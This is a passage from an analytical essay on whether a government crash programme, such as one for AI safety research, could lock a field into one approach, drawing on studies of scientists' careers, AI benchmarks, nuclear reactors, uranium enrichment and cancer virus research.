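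Careers may be the strongest of these forces. Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning venues in the decade before 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning (training networks with many layers) began to displace older statistical methods. Scientists who were already successful, or who belonged to established teams, changed direction more slowly. Those who stuck to their earlier topics published more papers, but after 2012 other researchers cited their work less.

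These are correlations from one unusually fast change, but they help distinguish lock-in of individual scientists from lock-in of a whole field. Many scientists did get stuck, understandably, because sticking with what they knew kept their output up. The field still moved on while they were active in it.

### The price of a change of direction

Myers's main study estimates switching costs. Scientists can seek biomedical research funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by proposing almost anything in an open competition, or by answering a "request for applications", for which an institute has set aside money for a particular subject. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to measure how similar each request was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. The data contain about 20 million scientist-request pairs, and the scientist applied in roughly one in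 1,800 of them.

More money and a closer match with their past work both made scientists more likely to apply. Myers compared the two effects, after allowing for the number of rivals each scientist would expect, and found that it took a fourfold increase in funding to move a scientist one standard deviation away from their past work. The abstract of an early draft, which appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution as *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small".

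One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, and lists three possible next projects spaced one standard deviation apart: a trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Most outsiders would see all three as the same line of work. The match with past work also matters most at the very top of the range. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the closest 1% had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

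It would therefore cost a crash programme less to hire people who already work on its chosen approach than to bring in anyone else. Myers (2024) reports in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, that scientists who are redirected to a new topic tend to stay there, so a director who later changed course would have to pay to redirect them again.

On the other hand, the same study gives a reason to let governments steer research. Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost. The NIH also often uses its requests to broaden research. Its staff told Myers that they look for "portfolio gaps", and a former director of its mental health institute listed neglected fields and high-risk work among the reasons for using requests. But the requests were small compared with biomedical research as a whole, and they did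 not come all at once. The figures also don't carry over directly to AI, where a researcher may need only new code and some computing time to try something else.

Switching costs slow a field's escape from a bad approach, but they can also protect it from herding. Myers's lectures discuss them alongside a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which scientists divide their time between a technology they can sell now and one that people may want later. Scientists who improve the later technology may be overtaken before the work earns them anything, so they spend less time on it than would be best for society. This shortfall grows with competition. But if changing fields is difficult, some people will still be working on the unfashionable technology when it is needed.

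### What happens when a leader dies

A prominent scientist may hold a field to one approach without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active when they died between 1975 and 2003. It compares 3,076 subfields in which they had recently worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. The timing of a death has little to do with the state of the science, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the death.

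After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while other scientists published 8.6% more. The increase in other scientists' output was largest for the most influential papers, with about 38% more in the top 1% by citations and no growth in little-cited papers. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive.

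Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous person in that person's own field. Few of the stars seem to have been in a position to block rivals, since only three of the 452 had sat on NIH grant panels in the five years before their deaths, and only three had edited journals. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star. Fewer outsiders also seemed to come in where the remaining researchers shared a narrow set of techniques, or where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals. The evidence for this is weaker, because it compares different kinds of subfield rather than the same subfield before and after a star's death.

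The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual problems, drew on ideas from elsewhere, and seldom overturned what was already known. So the fields had been missing good work but had not been committed to a gross error. The barrier also fell within a few years of one person's death, which makes this a much milder case of lock-in than the small coal wagons, which lasted four decades. The recovery depended on scientists in other fields who had their own posts and grants and could move in. A programme that hired most of the people capable of working on a problem would leave fewer such outsiders.

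### Does a bigger field move more slowly?

A crash programme would produce many more papers, and Chu and Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that a larger volume of papers can itself entrench old ideas. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

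| Papers published in the field that year | Year-to-year correlation of the 50 most-cited papers' ranks | Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 10,000 | – | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it was built on. Chu and Evans suggest two reasons for the pattern. First, overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors write papers that fit with those. Second, when too many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none gets enough to spread through the field.

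Chu and Evans admit that they cannot rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they age, so progress may slow partly because an old field has fewer major discoveries left. They did find that size had an effect beyond that of time, but citations are an indirect measure of progress, and researchers in a large field may cite a famous paper out of habit while doing something different. There are also clear exceptions. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, points out that deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR spread quickly through very large fields because a small laboratory could check for itself that they worked.

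### Benchmarks and the narrowing of AI

The US government once imposed a direction on AI research when the field was divided, somewhat as a crash programme for AI safety might. Koch and Peterson (2024) describe this in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews, archives and publication counts. From the 1950s to the 1980s, American agencies gave AI researchers large grants and little supervision. Most of the leading work was symbolic, meaning that researchers wrote down rules and facts for a computer to reason with. Rival camps argued without settling much, the promised products disappointed, and in the late 1980s the funding largely stopped.

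In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe a recording they had never seen, the team whose system got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat the only other entry, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Theorists had dismissed statistical models of that type as "dumb engineering". The next year five more teams took part, and the BBN model won easily.

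The format spread to translation, information retrieval and computer vision, and then to conferences with no connection to DARPA. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA's authority and money with making such contests the norm and helping the field move from symbolic AI to machine learning. Over time, a record score became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences.

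Koch and Peterson argue that this led to a monoculture. The contests rewarded accuracy, not how well people could explain a system, how little data it needed or how little it cost to run. Neural networks took over once graphics chips and large datasets made it possible to raise accuracy by building bigger ones. Several families of method, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, had competed on fairly equal terms before 2012, but after 2013 work on neural networks grew rapidly while research on the others stagnated. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's explanation that if only record scores bring prestige, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

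The history supports part of this argument. DARPA's contests narrowed what counted as success, and this effect lasted long after the programme ended. But they helped to dislodge the leading approach of 1987 rather than entrench it, in favour of one that experts had looked down on. The variety of methods then lasted another 25 years, because other qualities still mattered in journals and to theorists, and no method could yet achieve much higher accuracy than the others. The government did not give neural networks a head start either.

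It is also hard to call the result a mistake. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the one AlexNet won, researchers might have taken many more years to accept it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, introducing *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Critics still have good complaints about individual tests. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging papers by their ideas, cites findings that a method's rank often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported gains.

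The field lost qualities that accuracy doesn't measure, such as explainability. If explainable methods had received the same effort as neural networks, they might now be much better than they are, but nobody knows by how much. Arthur's steam car example has the same problem, because nobody knows how good steam cars would have become with as much development as petrol cars.

The contests show that a funder can have a more lasting effect on a field by choosing a test than by choosing a winner. A good test lets an outsider beat the favourite. If the test is poor, the whole field will improve at the wrong thing even as its scores rise every year.

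### How a well-connected group can agree too soon

Scientists can also settle on the wrong option merely by listening to one another, even if they have no equipment to pay off and no careers to protect. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model from economics.

Each researcher in the model has two methods to choose from. Everyone knows how often method A works. Method B is new, and is either a little better or a little worse. Each researcher starts with a different degree of confidence in B. Those who think B is probably better try it a number of times, and the rest use A. They then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, and choose again. If a run of bad luck persuades every researcher that B is worse, they all go back to A, and even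 if B is better they never find out, because using A produces no evidence about B.

An example with invented numbers shows why connections between researchers matter. Suppose A works half the time, and B works either 60% or 40% of the time. Three researchers each think there is a 60% chance that B works 60% of the time, and it does. Each tries B ten times. A researcher working alone will give up on B if it works four times or fewer. If the three pool their results, they will all give up on B if it works 14 times or fewer out of 30.

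| Chance of giving up on B after one round, although it is better | 10 trials each | 100 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| A single researcher working alone | 17% | 2% |
| All three, working alone | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |
| All three, pooling their results | 10% | 0.02% |

With ten trials each, pooling results lowers each researcher's chance of a mistake from 17% to 10%, but it makes the group about twenty times more likely to abandon B altogether. When researchers work apart, somebody usually carries on with B and can later convince the others if they have any contact. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everybody saw everybody's results agreed fastest, but they settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results.

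In a second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied the model to stomach ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication. If some researchers start out so sure of B that one bad study doesn't change their minds, the group can share all its results and still keep studying B for long enough. But if researchers are too stubborn and also communicate too little, the group takes far too long to agree on anything.

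Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with many other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few researchers, small experiments and little difference between the methods. In other settings, well-connected groups were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner. The right-hand column of the table shows why. With 100 trials each, the pooled results almost never mislead, so there are few errors for disagreement to prevent.

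In this model, a crash programme would make early agreement more likely by putting researchers in the same buildings and meetings, but it would also make that agreement less dangerous by paying for more researchers and larger experiments. The second effect should outweigh the first if experiments that money can buy now can reveal an approach's worth. If that worth will only become clear years later, on systems that do not exist yet, more experiments today may just make everyone confident in the same approach.

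### Where the comparison with technology fails

An abandoned research approach is much easier to restart than an abandoned industry. A technology that loses out also loses its factories, mechanics and customers, but a research idea remains available in published work. AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, but it was far larger and trained on graphics chips. Researchers could recover the old design 23 years later with almost no effort, whereas a carmaker who wanted to revive steam would have had to develop decades of missing engineering. Some research skills, however, pass only from person to person and are lost when a group breaks up.

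Scientists can also discover that their approach is wrong more easily than typists can. A typist on a slow keyboard still produces letters, but scientists are embarrassed in public when their theory keeps making false predictions or their system keeps losing to a rival they despise. Speech recognition researchers changed course within two contests. Such failures change minds only if both sides accept the test, and symbolic AI had survived for decades partly because its researchers had no test. A field in which nobody agrees on what would count as failure locks in more like keyboards do.

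Finally, researchers who reject the dominant approach can often keep working on another. In Arthur's model nobody chooses the losing option after lock-in, but science has many employers, countries and neighbouring disciplines, and some researchers are obstinate. A small group including Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks while other methods were in fashion. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, which within a few years ranked with the two established ones. Fields also decline on their own. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, a study of 1.5 million preprints, found that 91% of the fields in its sample fitted a single curve of growth, maturity and decline.

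This last protection is the one a government is best placed to remove. *Nonneutralities in Science Funding*, written from a free-market point of view, argues that all funding changes the direction of research, but that serious distortion is much more likely when the money comes from few sources. The paper gives examples but does not measure the effect, and a single funder can deliberately support rival approaches, as the NIH does when it requests research on neglected topics. But the neural network researchers did not need one office's approval to carry on. If a programme paid nearly everyone in a field, its critics would need its approval to stay in that field.

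## When has a crash programme fixed a technology's later course?

The United States moved some way towards having a single funder of research during the Second World War. In June 1940 President Roosevelt authorised a committee to put civilian scientists to work on military problems, and in 1941 the government enlarged it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth roughly $7.4 billion in 2020 prices. This more than doubled the government's previous research spending, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020).

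The economists Gross and Sampat (2020) traced the effects of the wartime research funding of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on American invention up to the 1970s in *America, Jump-started*. The American Economic Review published the final version in 2023. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) note that people who want to repeat the wartime effort often invoke the Manhattan Project. OSRD worked on a far wider range of problems, from radar to medical treatments, so statisticians can compare results across fields.

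Gross and Sampat grouped American patents into clusters by technology and county, and calculated the share of each cluster's wartime patents that OSRD had funded. They then compared how clusters with high and low shares grew after the war. Places with more laboratories and specialists had always produced more patents, but their lead had not been growing before the war, as Gross explained in the American Economic Association interview *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024). If their lead grew afterwards, the contracts are a likely cause. Gross and Sampat also compared American patents with British and French ones.

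By 1970, patenting in the technologies OSRD had backed was more than 50% higher in the United States than in Britain and France. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a Washington think tank's summary of a later draft, reports that within the United States, each doubling of OSRD's share of a cluster was associated with 30% more patents by 1970. The job estimates vary more between drafts. In the 2020 draft, a doubling of OSRD patents was associated with 60% to 65% more employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. In the 2023 draft, a doubling of OSRD's share was associated with more than twice as many high-tech manufacturing jobs in 1980. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but they differ so much that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

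In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD paid for a large radar laboratory at MIT, the number of patents a year roughly doubled towards the end of the war, fell back to its old level when the contracts ended, and then began to climb, while most other counties in the state stayed level. The wartime contracts did not pay for this later growth, which came from the universities, federal research centres and companies that had gathered around the wartime work. Increasing returns would produce this pattern. Most of the growth happened in counties that had already been strong in the same technologies before the war, so the programme mainly widened existing leads.

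Part of what looks like the lasting effect of wartime contracts may be the effect of later ones, because the American government went on buying electronics throughout the Cold War. France is also a poor guide to what American inventors would have done in peacetime, because it had spent four years under occupation. The comparisons between American counties avoid the problem with France, but they don't separate the effects of wartime contracts from those of later ones.

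A lasting change of direction is not necessarily lock-in to something worse. Patent counts cannot show whether electronics displaced a better use of the same engineers, and few people would call the growth of American electronics a mistake. The wartime contracts are evidence on only two of the four questions to ask of an alleged case, those about a head start and persistence. The other two, about a better rival and avoidable loss, have to be tested on a case in which rival technologies could have done the same job.

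### From submarines to power stations

Nuclear power is the case economists cite most. A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat. Most designs need a moderator to slow the neutrons that split the atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its main rivals in the 1950s used either graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant, or heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium. That would have deterred most countries, but the United States already had enrichment plants from its bomb programme.

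Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used Arthur's model to explain why light water reactors came to dominate. Cowan argued that although engineers considered the design inferior to others, the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily, so it was too far ahead to catch by the time the others were ready for the market.

The Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water without drawing in air for a diesel engine. Before engineers had finished studying the alternatives, Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its reactor programme, chose the pressurised-water reactor, a light-water reactor that keeps its water liquid under high pressure. The Navy tried one alternative at sea, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in the submarine Seawolf. John Lindberg, a researcher on nuclear risk, explains in Nuclear Engineering International that the sodium reactor had better characteristics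 on paper but proved less reliable. The Navy then settled on pressurised water. By the end of 1960 it had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33.

This choice made sense for a navy, which will pay a lot for a compact reactor that does not break down at sea. An electricity company cares much more about the cost of each unit of power, and nobody had chosen the design with that in mind.

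The design reached the power industry through Shippingport, a power station in Pennsylvania that began producing electricity in December 1957. Rickover had been developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and he proposed the station so that his engineers could keep learning if the government shelved the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear research, wanted to do more research before anyone built a station, but it lost the argument.

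Westinghouse and General Electric, the Navy's two main reactor contractors, then began selling light-water stations on turnkey contracts, under which the builder fixes the price in advance and bears any extra cost. In 1963 General Electric offered the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey, promising electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the costs the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that the owner of a better technology could rescue it by selling below cost at first. In this case the owners of the leading technology sold below cost, and they could already draw on the Navy's experience.

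European governments added to light water's lead. The French had hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear community, would spread their gas-and-graphite reactor across the continent, but American subsidies for European stations covered only types that had been tested in the United States. When Europeans began to replace their own design with light water, American utilities took this as a sign that light water was good, and the rush of American orders reassured the Europeans in turn.

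It is less clear how much of the lead came from real experience. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing the second cut it by another 4%. If so, a rival that was equally good on paper would have started about 16% behind on cost, but a determined sponsor could have closed most of that gap by paying the extra cost of two plants, a small obstacle for a government.

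The historians Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian put more weight on manufacturers' promises. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation behind it produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor that utilities ordered that year was to produce 926. Nobody had run a reactor of that size, so the buyers had little experience to learn from. They relied on manufacturers' claims that each bigger generation would be far cheaper, and those claims were badly wrong. The expectation that a technology will win can therefore lock it in before experience has improved it.

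### Was light water the wrong reactor?

Light-water reactors had a head start that owed little to their merits for civilian power, and they have kept their lead. Lindberg notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, but light-water reactors later took over almost completely, even among new orders. Regulators wrote their rules as light-water reactors spread, so a company with a different design now has to go through licensing procedures that suit light water.

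It is much harder to show that a better reactor lost. Cowan's evidence includes load factors (the share of a reactor's maximum output that it actually delivers) up to 1987, which were higher for heavy-water reactors than for light-water ones. Averaging within each country first raises light water's figure a lot, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but heavy water stays ahead. Lindberg adds that light-water reactors use their fuel inefficiently and produce waste that is harder to manage. Neither point establishes what electricity from a mature rival would have cost. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit as the sole survivor, and nobody can observe that benefit for a reactor that was not the sole survivor.

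Canada and the Soviet Union did give other designs a long trial. Canada built heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium, and most of the favourable evidence about heavy water comes from them. The Soviet Union built a series of water-cooled graphite reactors alongside its pressurised-water reactors. One of the graphite reactors exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, which shows that an alternative to the leading design was not necessarily better.

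Britain is the most useful case because it deliberately chose against light water reactors. Its first commercial reactors used gas and graphite, and were developed from reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. In 1964, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*, the government asked for bids to build either an improved version, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, or an American water-cooled design. It chose the British design in 1965. The first station, Dungeness B, did not start up until December 1982, by which time it had cost more than five times the original estimate.

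In 1977 the economist David Henderson called the reactor and the supersonic airliner Concorde "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". Kelsey (2023) checked the official records in *When Missions Fail* and agreed with part of Henderson's explanation. The state engineers who favoured these projects had great influence over the advice that reached ministers, while officials with doubts worked in separate departments and could not easily combine their arguments. The Atomic Energy Authority, which designed the reactor, had over 41,000 employees in the early 1960s and received almost a third of the government's civil research money. Kelsey disputes Henderson's claim that nobody learned anything, because officials cut both programmes sharply in the 1970s.

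If Henderson was right about the size of the loss, Britain would have done better with light water, Cowan's supposedly inferior technology. But in *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, a series of blog posts on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones shows how much Henderson's estimate depends on the assumed cost of light water. Henderson put the loss at up to £2.1 billion by comparing the British stations with American ones at an estimated £132 per kilowatt in 1973 prices. At that rate, Sizewell B, the pressurised-water station that Britain eventually built, should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. Sizewell B was a one-off and would probably have become cheaper with repetition, but Dungeness B might have too. The gas-cooled stations also improved with age. Cowan noted their good reliability from the mid-1980s, and in 2019 they were producing about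 as much electricity as all of Britain's wind farms. In a later article, *The UK*, Henderson still thought his estimates were "arguably not far off the mark".

The British evidence shows that an American head start could not by itself shut out rivals to light water in a country whose government owned the utility, employed the designers and was prepared to pay. It does not show whether light water was the best reactor or a poor one. Britain then had trouble moving away from its own design. The government decided on a pressurised-water station in 1980, 15 years after choosing the gas-cooled reactor, and the station was not running until 1995.

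Cost estimates from 1954 gave a government no grounds for choosing a rival to light water. That year the engineer Theodore Stern collected American cost studies, in which the cheapest electricity, at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour, was expected from a light-water design and the most expensive, at 10.3 mills, from a reactor with graphite and sodium. Stern warned that even this difference might lie within the margin of uncertainty. That was a good reason to find out more before building anything, as the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to do. Light water therefore meets the tests of a head start and persistence, but nobody has established that a better rival lost. If there was an avoidable error, it was to stop investigating other designs so early.

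### The centrifuge

The enrichment plants that made light-water reactors practical in America are also a case of lock-in, and a stronger one, because engineers later built the technology that had first been passed over and it prevailed almost everywhere.

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only slightly heavier. Gaseous diffusion separates the two by pushing a uranium gas through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules get through a little more readily, so repeating the step thousands of times enriches the gas in uranium-235. Pumping the gas takes an enormous amount of electricity. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas in a cylinder at high speed, so the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones near the middle.

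At the start of the war, the centrifuge was the favoured method. Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia had used one to separate chlorine isotopes in the 1930s, and in 1941 the government gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as diffusion. That November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the centrifuge looked practical and was further advanced than diffusion. Engineers planned a pilot plant with 24 machines.

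A year later the centrifuge looked less promising, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*. Beams's machine was separating only 60% as much uranium as theory predicted, and a small plant expected to need 6,000 centrifuges might now need 25,000. At Westinghouse, the full-size model shook violently at certain speeds, its seals leaked, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. On 12 November 1942 the committee in charge of the project decided to build full-scale plants for diffusion and for a third method, which separated the isotopes with magnets. The centrifuge kept a small research budget until January 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, decided the work was not worth continuing.

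The centrifuge may have been closer to success than that decision suggests. In *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, Reed found from army documents that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at near-production speeds, and pilot units had come close to the theoretical level of enrichment. Waters (2003) reports in *The American Gas Centrifuge* that one of the shorter machines ran for 93 days. These better results came after the government had committed to the other plants.

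The remaining mechanical problems had simple solutions. The Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe worked on centrifuges with colleagues while a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the war. They stood the cylinder on the tip of a needle, let it settle into balance in loose bearings instead of forcing it to turn about a fixed axis, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. In "The End of Manhattan" (2012), the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp argued that engineers had known of all these techniques before the Manhattan Project began, most of them since about 1900. In "Zippe's Centrifuges", Wellerstein (2012) draws a lesson about organisation from Kemp's history. The Manhattan Project tried several methods at once, but it usually entrusted each to one laboratory under one leading scientist. When Beams's group failed to make the centrifuge reliable, the managers concluded that centrifuges did not work.

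Zippe came to Virginia in 1958 and reproduced his machine at Beams's university. Figures from Waters show how different the machine was from the larger of the two wartime designs. They give output in separative work units, the industry's measure of how much enriching a machine does.

| | Wartime long centrifuge | Zippe's centrifuge, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 feet 4 inches | 13 inches |
| Thickness of cylinder wall | 0.5 inches | 0.032 inches |
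| Power source | Steam turbine | Small electric motor |
| Output per year | 1 unit | 0.45 units |

Zippe's machine drew less than 10 watts. Running all year, it would use at most 88 kilowatt-hours to do 0.45 units of work, or just under 200 kilowatt-hours per unit. A diffusion plant needs about 2,400. The centrifuge figure is slightly too low, because a real plant has other equipment to run, but tuning could not have made diffusion competitive on electricity.

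### Why did America stay with diffusion?

The United States ran its last diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, until 2013. World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed* describes it as the last in operation worldwide. That was nearly 70 years after Groves dropped the centrifuge, but the reasons for staying with diffusion changed over that time, and the wartime programme was only partly responsible.

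Until the late 1950s, the United States stayed with diffusion mainly because Americans believed the war had settled the question. Beams's laboratory took up centrifuges again in the late 1940s, when stronger materials became available, but the government put its money into new diffusion plants, including Paducah, which it built in under two years for about $800 million. Dropping the centrifuge had been reasonable during the war, because Groves needed a method that would work in time. The Manhattan Project could also change course when it had to, as when it redesigned the plutonium bomb in 1944. After the war the deadline no longer applied, but officials went on treating a judgement about what could be ready by 1945 as a judgement about the technology. This is the clearest example of lock-in in this history, and it happened because people had stopped gathering evidence about the rejected option.

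That excuse no longer held by about 1960. The government hired Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, to build a small set of linked centrifuges based on Zippe's. According to Kemp's research, cited in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a team of no more than 15 people mastered the machine and ran the set at 80% efficiency in 15 months. Changing the direction of the research therefore took little time or money. The government had commissioned the work to judge the machine's economics and the danger that other countries would use it to make bombs in secret, and had no plan to build even a pilot plant.

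By then the obstacle was the existing diffusion plants. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, records that American officials had compared centrifuges with these plants and judged them not to be a viable alternative. Building and running a new centrifuge plant had to cost less than just running a diffusion plant that taxpayers had already paid for. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that keeping the old plants was efficient, and they may be right. David's reply also applies, since the old plants existed only because of the earlier choice.

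The government did choose the centrifuge when it needed new capacity. By the mid-1970s customers had booked all the output of the three American diffusion plants, and in 1976 Congress authorised a diffusion extension to one of them. In 1977 President Carter ordered a centrifuge plant instead. GAO's *Centrifuge Enrichment* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, said the gains might be worth the risk, partly because finding enough electricity for more diffusion would be difficult. On this evidence, the wartime choice of diffusion had delayed the centrifuge by one generation of plants.

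The government then abandoned the centrifuge plant in June 1985, after spending more than $3 billion. Demand for enriched uranium was falling, the world had too many enrichment plants, and a new method using lasers looked promising. Only two months earlier, engineers had shown that an improved centrifuge could do about 85% more work than the one in the plant. The laser method never became competitive, and the company that had inherited the government's enrichment business dropped the method in 1999 and went back to centrifuges. When Paducah closed in 2013, the company had only a pilot operation to replace it and had to rely on its stocks and on Russian uranium. The mistaken choice of lasers explains these last decades better than any decision Groves made.

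The Dutch and West Germans had no diffusion plants of their own to protect and wanted to end their dependence on American enriched uranium. They joined Britain to form Urenco, which enriched uranium with centrifuges on an industrial scale. The Soviet Union is a better comparison with the United States, because it too had built diffusion plants in a rush to get the bomb. It kept a centrifuge group going at the same time and later moved its enrichment to centrifuges, which shows that a crash programme based on diffusion did not have to lead to 60 years of diffusion. But France built a large new diffusion plant in the 1970s and ran it until 2012, so preferring diffusion was not only an American mistake.

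On the four questions, the centrifuge is a stronger case than light water. Diffusion's head start came from a deadline and the failure of one laboratory, a much better rival existed, and the effects outlasted the war by decades. Whether the loss was avoidable depends on the date. In 1942 the techniques needed to fix the centrifuge existed, but nobody knew how to fix it, and waiting could have delayed the bomb. In the late 1940s the government could have paid a second laboratory to try, for a tiny fraction of what it spent on Paducah.

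### The cases nobody writes about

Light water and diffusion are famous because they look like lock-in. Cowan and Kemp each began with a surprising outcome and worked back to its cause, so their two histories cannot show how often crash programmes cause lock-in. Estimating that would require a list of all crash programmes, including those that had no effect on later technologies. Gross and Sampat avoided this problem by counting every OSRD-funded invention, but their measure cannot be used to judge whether a technology took a good direction.

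Some crash programmes did not fix a technology's later course. The committee that chose diffusion in November 1942 chose magnetic separation at the same meeting. The government built a huge magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched most of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then shut nearly all of it down by the end of 1946 because diffusion was cheaper. Diffusion stayed in use for almost 70 years and magnetic separation for only about three, although the same committee chose both under the same deadline. Lasers were the only enrichment method the American government researched after 1985, but they were still passed over for centrifuges in 1999.

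Concorde did not set the course of civil aviation either, although its supporters expected it to. Its planners were in less of a hurry, but more than 24,000 people were working on it in Britain alone in the early 1970s. Almost no airlines bought it, and the industry went on building slower aircraft.

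## What happened when governments rushed a science that was not yet understood?

The engineers choosing how to enrich uranium in 1942 disagreed about which machines to use, but they agreed about the physics. Alignment researchers have no such agreed science, and cancer researchers had none when Congress gave them a large new budget in 1971. When he was head of the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, Craig Thompson said that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the Moon landings, but that nobody understands all the basic science needed to engineer a solution to cancer.

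The United States, Japan and the European Union have each spent heavily on a single idea before scientists had settled the basics. Such a programme can cause lasting lock-in, in which researchers keep following its chosen approach after the funding ends because so much depends on it. Or it can cause temporary waste, in which people lose money and years but move on to something better when the programme ends.

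### The hunt for a human cancer virus

Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, but by the 1930s most cancer researchers had stopped looking to viruses to explain human cancer, because people didn't seem to catch it from each other. Interest returned in the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross and others found viruses that caused leukaemia in mice. The polio vaccine also helped revive interest. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that a charity's aggressive campaign had produced the vaccine much sooner than most experts predicted, and that many polio virologists then needed a new problem to work on.

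In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) started a programme to find a human leukaemia virus and develop a vaccine against it. The NCI later widened the search to other cancers and renamed the programme the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its annual budget grew from $10 million at the start to $49 million in its eighth year, according to *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade 1971), a news report in Science. MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts the NCI's spending on cancer virus research over 15 years at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the Human Genome Project cost. That total probably covers more than this programme, because 15 years at $49 million would come to only a little over $4 billion in 2017 dollars.

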